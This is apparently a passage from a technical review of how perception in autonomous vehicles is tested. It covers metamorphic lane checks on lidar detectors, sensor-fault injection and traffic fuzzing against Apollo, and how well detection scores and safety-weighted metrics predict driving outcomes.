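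Both lane checks use the strip of road that the test vehicle is about to drive along. In the simplest form, a test fails the "shift out" check if an object's source box overlaps the strip but its follow-up box doesn't. The vehicle might then drive into the object. A test fails the "shift into" check if only the follow-up box overlaps the strip, in which case the vehicle might brake for no reason.

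The following example uses a lane 3.5 metres wide, so its edges are 1.75 metres from its centre. All three cars are 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, and the overlap check requires an IoU of at least 0.7. The middle columns give the distances from the lane's centre to the sides of each box.

| Car | Source box | Follow-up box | IoU | Overlap check | Lane checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked at the roadside | 1.5 to 3.3 m | 1.8 to 3.6 m | 0.71 | Pass | Fail (shift out) |
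| Two lanes away | 4.1 to 5.9 m | 3.5 to 5.3 m | 0.50 | Fail | Pass |
| Directly ahead, box moves 3 m farther away | −0.9 to 0.9 m | −0.9 to 0.9 m | 0.20 | Fail | Pass |

The lane checks are meant to remove harmless failures, such as the one involving the car two lanes away. They can also find errors that the overlap check misses, as with the parked car. It sticks out 25 centimetres into the lane, but a shift of only 30 centimetres in its detected position puts it entirely outside.

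Both lane checks can miss a dangerous error in the distance to the third car. If the test vehicle follows it at 15 metres but the detector puts it at 18, the vehicle has less room to brake than its software calculates. Both checks still pass because the detected box stays in the lane.

A tester must also decide how to treat boxes that disappear. Counting a missing box as outside the lane makes the "shift out" check cover lost objects. If the tester compares only boxes detected in both the original and the transformed input, a detector that has lost the car ahead still passes the check.

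Speth and Pretschner's *GeMTest* is a general tool in which the input change and the output comparison are separate functions, which lets the tester replace an overlap check with a lane check without writing new transformations.

### Pedestrians who are not in the lane yet

Suppose the test vehicle is moving at 36 kilometres an hour, or 10 metres a second. A pedestrian 30 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right of the lane's centre is walking towards the centre at 1.5 metres a second. When the vehicle reaches the pedestrian three seconds later, the pedestrian is half a metre past the centre, directly in front of it. If a change to the scan makes the detector lose this pedestrian, neither lane check fails, because the source box was never in the lane.

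Widening the strip with distance would help. In this example, it would have to extend an extra 4.5 metres to each side at 30 metres ahead, to allow for how far a pedestrian could walk in three seconds. The strip would then include most of the pavement and bring back many harmless failures. A car approaching from a side road at 50 kilometres an hour covers 42 metres in the same three seconds, so no strip of sensible width would include it.

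On a curve with a radius of 200 metres, the road 40 metres ahead lies 4 metres to one side of a straight line from the vehicle, so a tester who used a straight strip would be checking the neighbouring lane at that distance.

The 342 failures are therefore a good place to start looking, as Speth and colleagues recommend, but they are not an estimate of how many of the 48,000 were dangerous. Some may also be false alarms caused by errors in the source output.

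### From a lost box to a wrong manoeuvre

Failing to detect a pedestrian for a few frames may not affect the driving, even if the pedestrian is in the middle of the lane. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the pedestrian is 30 metres away, the car can start braking up to 1.3 seconds late, which is 13 frames at ten frames a second. At 15 metres the margin is only about two frames, so a two-frame gap in detection that would be harmless at 30 metres uses up all of it.

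Tracking can bridge such gaps, but it can also make an error last longer. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) built a simulated driving system that passes an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. This rule removes brief false detections. But if a missed frame restarts the count and the detector misses every fourth frame of a pedestrian who has just come into view, the planner never receives the pedestrian, even though the detector finds them in 75% of frames.

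The same system calculates an object's speed from its last two box positions, so it is sensitive to small position errors like those that changed predicted paths in the tests by Pham and colleagues.

Fusion may supply the missing object from another sensor or, as in the OpenPilot crashes, discard a correct reading. The planner can also recover from an error, because it calculates a new path several times a second and usually replaces a single bad plan before the car has moved far. Errors that persist in the same direction are harder to correct. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), severe camera disturbances sometimes immediately stopped the vehicle from making progress, and sometimes caused a failure later as deviations from its path built up.

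A simple formula shows how perception and driving decisions combine. Let p be the probability that perception fails on a hazard, q₀ the probability of an accident when perception works, and q₁ the probability when it fails. The risk per hazard is

(1 − p) · q₀ + p · q₁

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a more detailed model of this kind, with failure rates of one in a million to one in 100,000 for driving decisions after a correct detection. It concludes that these decision failures account for most of the risk, because perception failures are rare and cause harm only if the driving software mishandles the same hazard.

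This conclusion depends on how rare perception failures are. If q₀ is one in a million and q₁ is one in 100, perception failures contribute more than half of the risk when p exceeds about one in 10,000. Zhou and Sun's violation rates for Apollo can't be used as p because they are rates per frame, not per hazard.

### Broken sensors in Apollo

Corrupting the sensor data and watching how the car drives can show how much perception error the rest of the system can tolerate. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* presents FADE, a tool that does this with Apollo in a simulator. FADE has 16 types of camera fault and eight types of lidar fault. Some are damage, such as a cracked lens or a lidar knocked out of position, and others come from the surroundings, such as mud, raindrops or another vehicle's lidar.

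For each fault, the tool generates 100 traffic scenarios and proceeds as follows:

1. It runs Apollo without the fault and keeps the scenario only if nothing goes wrong.
2. It adds the fault with several random settings, for example different angles for a tilted lidar.
3. It runs Apollo again with each setting and compares the two drives.
4. A genetic algorithm combines and alters the most harmful settings, looking for ones that bring the car closer to a collision or farther from its original path.

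A violation means colliding, blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light or failing to reach the destination. The comparison effectively tests a metamorphic relation for the whole system, which is that a drive that is safe with working sensors should remain safe when one is faulty.

The table gives average results for some of the faults. The figures appear to be the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which more than five settings of the fault caused a violation.

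| Camera fault | Scenarios | Lidar fault | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Changed angle | 95.0 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Changed position | 90.6 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Rain, snow or mud on the cover | 85.8 |
| Wrong white balance | 9.4 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Changed angle | 0.6 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | Circuit noise | 51.0 |

Apollo coped with a misaligned camera in nearly every scenario but with a misaligned lidar in hardly any. According to the study, this is because Apollo relies on lidar to locate obstacles and can use it to correct the camera, but cannot use the camera to correct the lidar. This is plausible, but the comparison also depends on how far the tool was allowed to turn each sensor. The study argues that its search adapts to any range of settings, but a wider range contains more harmful settings for the search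 to find.

The white-balance fault made Apollo misread traffic lights. When the image turned reddish, Apollo mistook a green light for red and stopped. A yellowish tint led it to mistake a yellow light for green and drive on.

The search targets the worst settings, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary driving. Random settings caused fewer violations. The study also doesn't divide the violations by type or severity, so it is unclear in how many of the 95 scenarios with a changed lidar angle the car collided and in how many it only failed to arrive. Requiring more than five harmful settings gives some protection against chance differences between runs, but repeated runs without any fault would have measured those differences directly.

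The study also tested Apollo with fog and rain from an existing benchmark for camera and lidar data. It found violations in an average of 0.3 of 100 scenarios with fog, compared with 25.8 with rain. In Kilic and colleagues' tests, however, simulated fog sharply lowered lidar detectors' scores. The fog models and detectors differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. But fog mainly removes distant objects, and a car in town traffic can often drive safely without detecting them.

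A misaligned lidar can also cause harm without violating any relation on the detector's output. If a bump turns the sensor 2 degrees to one side, a car 40 metres ahead appears 1.4 metres from its true position. A perfectly equivariant detector passes the rotation test because its boxes turn with the scan, but it still reports every obstacle in the wrong place.

### From the simulator to a real vehicle

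The testers then tried five of the faults on a real vehicle running Apollo 6.0. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a bright torch at both sensors. For each fault, they made five selections of ten simulated violations and tried to reproduce them.

| Fault | Simulated violations that recurred |
|---|---|
| Covered camera lens | 60% |
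| Confetti on the lens | 62% |
| Lidar moved | 80% |
| Lidar turned | 82% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% |

This is better evidence than simulation alone, since the real car processed real sensor data. However, cardboard boxes stood in for other road users, and a detector may treat a box differently from a pedestrian or a car even when the sensors work. The study reports no drives past the same boxes without the fault, which would have shown how often the vehicle failed anyway. It also didn't repeat on the vehicle any scenarios that Apollo had handled safely in simulation, so it doesn't measure how many real failures the simulator misses.

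### Searching for traffic that makes Apollo crash

Other tools change the traffic rather than the sensor data. Han and Zhou (2020), in *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran Apollo in a simulation where obstacles could suddenly appear or disappear. Many crashes in such a simulation are unavoidable, so they don't show that the driving software is at fault. For example, no driver could avoid a lorry that appears 5 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour.

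Han and Zhou therefore used metamorphic relations in an unusual way, to separate genuine failures from false alarms after the crashes had happened. One such relation might require that the car no longer crash when the same lorry appears much farther away. If the car still hits the lorry despite having plenty of room to stop, the software is probably at fault. They recorded a genuine failure rate of 3.7%, and the Apollo team confirmed some of the failures they reported.

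That rate applies to deliberately unrealistic traffic, so it doesn't estimate how often Apollo fails on a real road. Still, an obstacle that vanishes and returns gives the planning software much the same input as one that the detector keeps losing. The method can therefore help test how well later stages handle flickering detections, which the flicker checks don't measure.

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* starts instead with detection mistakes. Its tool, SimsV, repeatedly changes the obstacles in a simulated scene and their positions and paths. The simulator supplies the ground truth, so the tool can favour scenes in which Apollo 7.0 misses more obstacles. Another version favours scenes that activate more of the detectors' internal units. The tool's developers then examined the most dangerous scenes and found severe problems,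 including collisions.

If a collision follows a missed obstacle, the miss may have caused it, but the planner might have crashed anyway. Replaying the scene with the simulator's true list of objects in place of Apollo's detections would be a useful check. When the tool measures the networks' activity, it slows the simulation to a fifth of normal speed so that Apollo doesn't drop frames. Those runs are unlikely to reveal failures caused by slow detection, such as the Autoware car that stopped and never changed lanes.

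### How well detector scores predict driving

Schreier and colleagues directly measured how detection relates to driving. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave 16 detectors. They tested each detector on the same 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in the CARLA simulator, with the same tracker, planner and controller. They then correlated several detection scores with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

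| Detection score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Mean difference between planned paths | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| AP weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Difference at the end of planned paths | 0.70 | 0.65 |

These correlations omit the sign, since a better detector has fewer collisions. The nuScenes score matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU, and also counts errors in size, heading and speed. Giving nearby objects more weight in AP raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96 but lowered its correlation with the driving score.

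These correlations are strong, but they come from only 16 detectors. A 95% interval for AP's correlation with the driving score runs from about 0.51 to 0.93, and the true uncertainty is larger because the detectors come in eight related pairs. The order of the top three scores could easily change with another set of detectors.

The method also favours the detection scores, because Schreier and colleagues calculated them from recordings of the same drives whose outcomes they were trying to predict. A developer normally has a score from one dataset and wants to know how the car will drive elsewhere.

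Studies of steering models have been less encouraging. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two models with similar average errors on recorded data. One completed most of its simulated drives, while the other crashed in all of them, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A single large error in a bend hardly changes the average over a whole drive. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) considers tests of the model alone ineffective for vehicles in use, because nobody can trace how small prediction errors lead to a failure.

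But some of the evidence on steering is more positive. Schreier and colleagues report that Haq and colleagues concluded that recorded data can't be used for safety tests of steering, but that a later replication with an improved method found a closer relationship. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes it as unclear whether current tests on recorded data adequately reflect performance on the road.

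The most recent lidar evidence, from *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, conflicts with Schreier and colleagues' correlations. It found that a large loss of detection performance was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the whole system to fail. Some lidar disturbances caused failures, mostly collisions, even at the lowest intensity. Two disturbances affected the detector in similar ways as their intensity rose, but only one made the vehicle fail.

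The two findings can both be true. Schreier and colleagues compared detectors of differing quality, averaging over 36 busy routes, so each detector's weaknesses had many chances to affect the driving. The 2026 study looked at particular disturbances, where the outcome depends on which object the detector loses and when. A metamorphic violation is a single event, so its effect depends on the same details. A detector with half as many violations may well lead to better driving on average, but that does little to show which of its remaining violations would cause a crash.

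### Scores that take the driving into account

AP can treat a distant parked car and a child in the road alike. One remedy is to score the detector by its effect on the planned path. *Planning KL-divergence* (PKL) uses two runs of a planner, one with the true objects and one with the detected ones. Each run gives a probability for every position the car might take over the next few seconds, and PKL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. A score of 0 means the detector's errors did not change these probabilities.

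A simplified example has only two options, braking and driving on. With the true objects, the planner gives braking a probability of 0.9. After the detector misses a pedestrian, this falls to 0.2. The divergence is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15

If the detector instead misses a parked car far away and the probability of braking falls only to 0.88, the divergence is 0.002. An ordinary test counts each error as one missed object. But faults in the planner also affect PKL, so if the planner ignores pedestrians, a detector that misses them still gets a good score.

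The *object criticality model* in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2023) does not use a planner. It weights each object by its distance from the vehicle, how close the two will come if neither changes speed or direction, and how soon that will happen. The pedestrian who was about to step into the lane is 30 metres away and will pass within half a metre of the car's position in about three seconds. The model can therefore treat a pedestrian as critical even when the lane checks ignore them.

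The weights are then used to calculate precision and recall. Suppose three objects have weights of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the detector misses only the first. Its ordinary recall is two-thirds, but it has found only 0.3 of a total weight of 1.2, so its weighted recall is 25%. Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes and found that, in several settings, the ones that ranked highest on the dataset's usual score were not the best by the weighted measures. The weighting model assumes constant speed and direction, so it can give too little weight to a child standing at the kerb who is about to run.

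Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether either approach measures safety. They ran a lidar detector on nuScenes scenes and calculated both scores for cars in 894 scenes with the detector's unaltered output, 923 with a false detection added and 739 with a detection removed. They concluded that both scores indicate safety but capture different aspects of it, and recommended using them together.

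This comparison is useful, but nuScenes consists of recordings, so no car reacts to the altered detections and there are no crashes or near misses to check the scores against. Schreier and colleagues had driving outcomes, and their two planner-based scores predicted collisions less well than plain AP. However, they measured the distance between planned paths instead of using PKL, and they used only one planner, so PKL and the criticality model still lack a direct test against driving outcomes.

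Both methods could make metamorphic tests more selective. A tester could run the planner on the source detections and the follow-up detections and count a violation only when the planned paths differ by more than a set amount. This needs no ground truth, though it would still raise a false alarm when the path improves.

### Why test the detector alone

The simplest reason to test a detector on its own is that it takes less time. In Schreier and colleagues' experiment, driving the routes took three days, while calculating the detection scores took about four minutes per detector once the recordings existed. A developer can also run module-level tests after every change to the detector, long before the complete car is ready to drive.

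Tests on recorded scans can also reveal a fault before it causes unsafe driving. A detector that loses pedestrians for a second at a time causes harm only when a pedestrian is in the way during that second. If this happens in one simulated drive out of 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 drives for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A test on recorded scans can expose the same fault on any pedestrian in view, wherever the car is going. Han and Zhou's and FADE's searches reduce the number of drives needed by targeting problematic scenarios, but each candidate still requires a full simulation.

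Developers seem to value both levels. In a survey reported in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 75% of participants tested individual modules, and 70% of that group tested perception. Only a quarter of the module testers worked in industry, so the figures reflect researchers' habits more than manufacturers'.

The main argument against module tests is that they waste effort. If only a few hundred of 48,000 failures matter, the two working years spent looking at them could be better used. Repairing harmless violations may even make a detector worse at something important. But a relation doesn't have to separate harmful violations from harmless ones perfectly. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) points out that relations, unlike a full specification, can usefully guide testing without being complete.

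A car can also drive dangerously when its detector makes no mistakes. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined eight automated driving programs at junctions and other places where the car has to choose whether to wait or go. All eight sometimes set off when they could not clear the junction before another vehicle arrived. At junctions with traffic lights, one left its planned route from every starting position tested. Metamorphic relations on the detector's boxes would not expose these decision errors.

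A doctoral thesis, *Between environmental perception and decision-making*, tests a particular decision-making program in simulation with imperfect perception and derives requirements that the detector must meet. A tester could use such requirements to set tolerances for a metamorphic relation. For example, if the program can safely handle a missed detection of a car 50 metres ahead for half a second, the relation need only flag longer misses at that distance. The tolerances would apply only to that program, and its developers would have to derive them again after changing how it drives.
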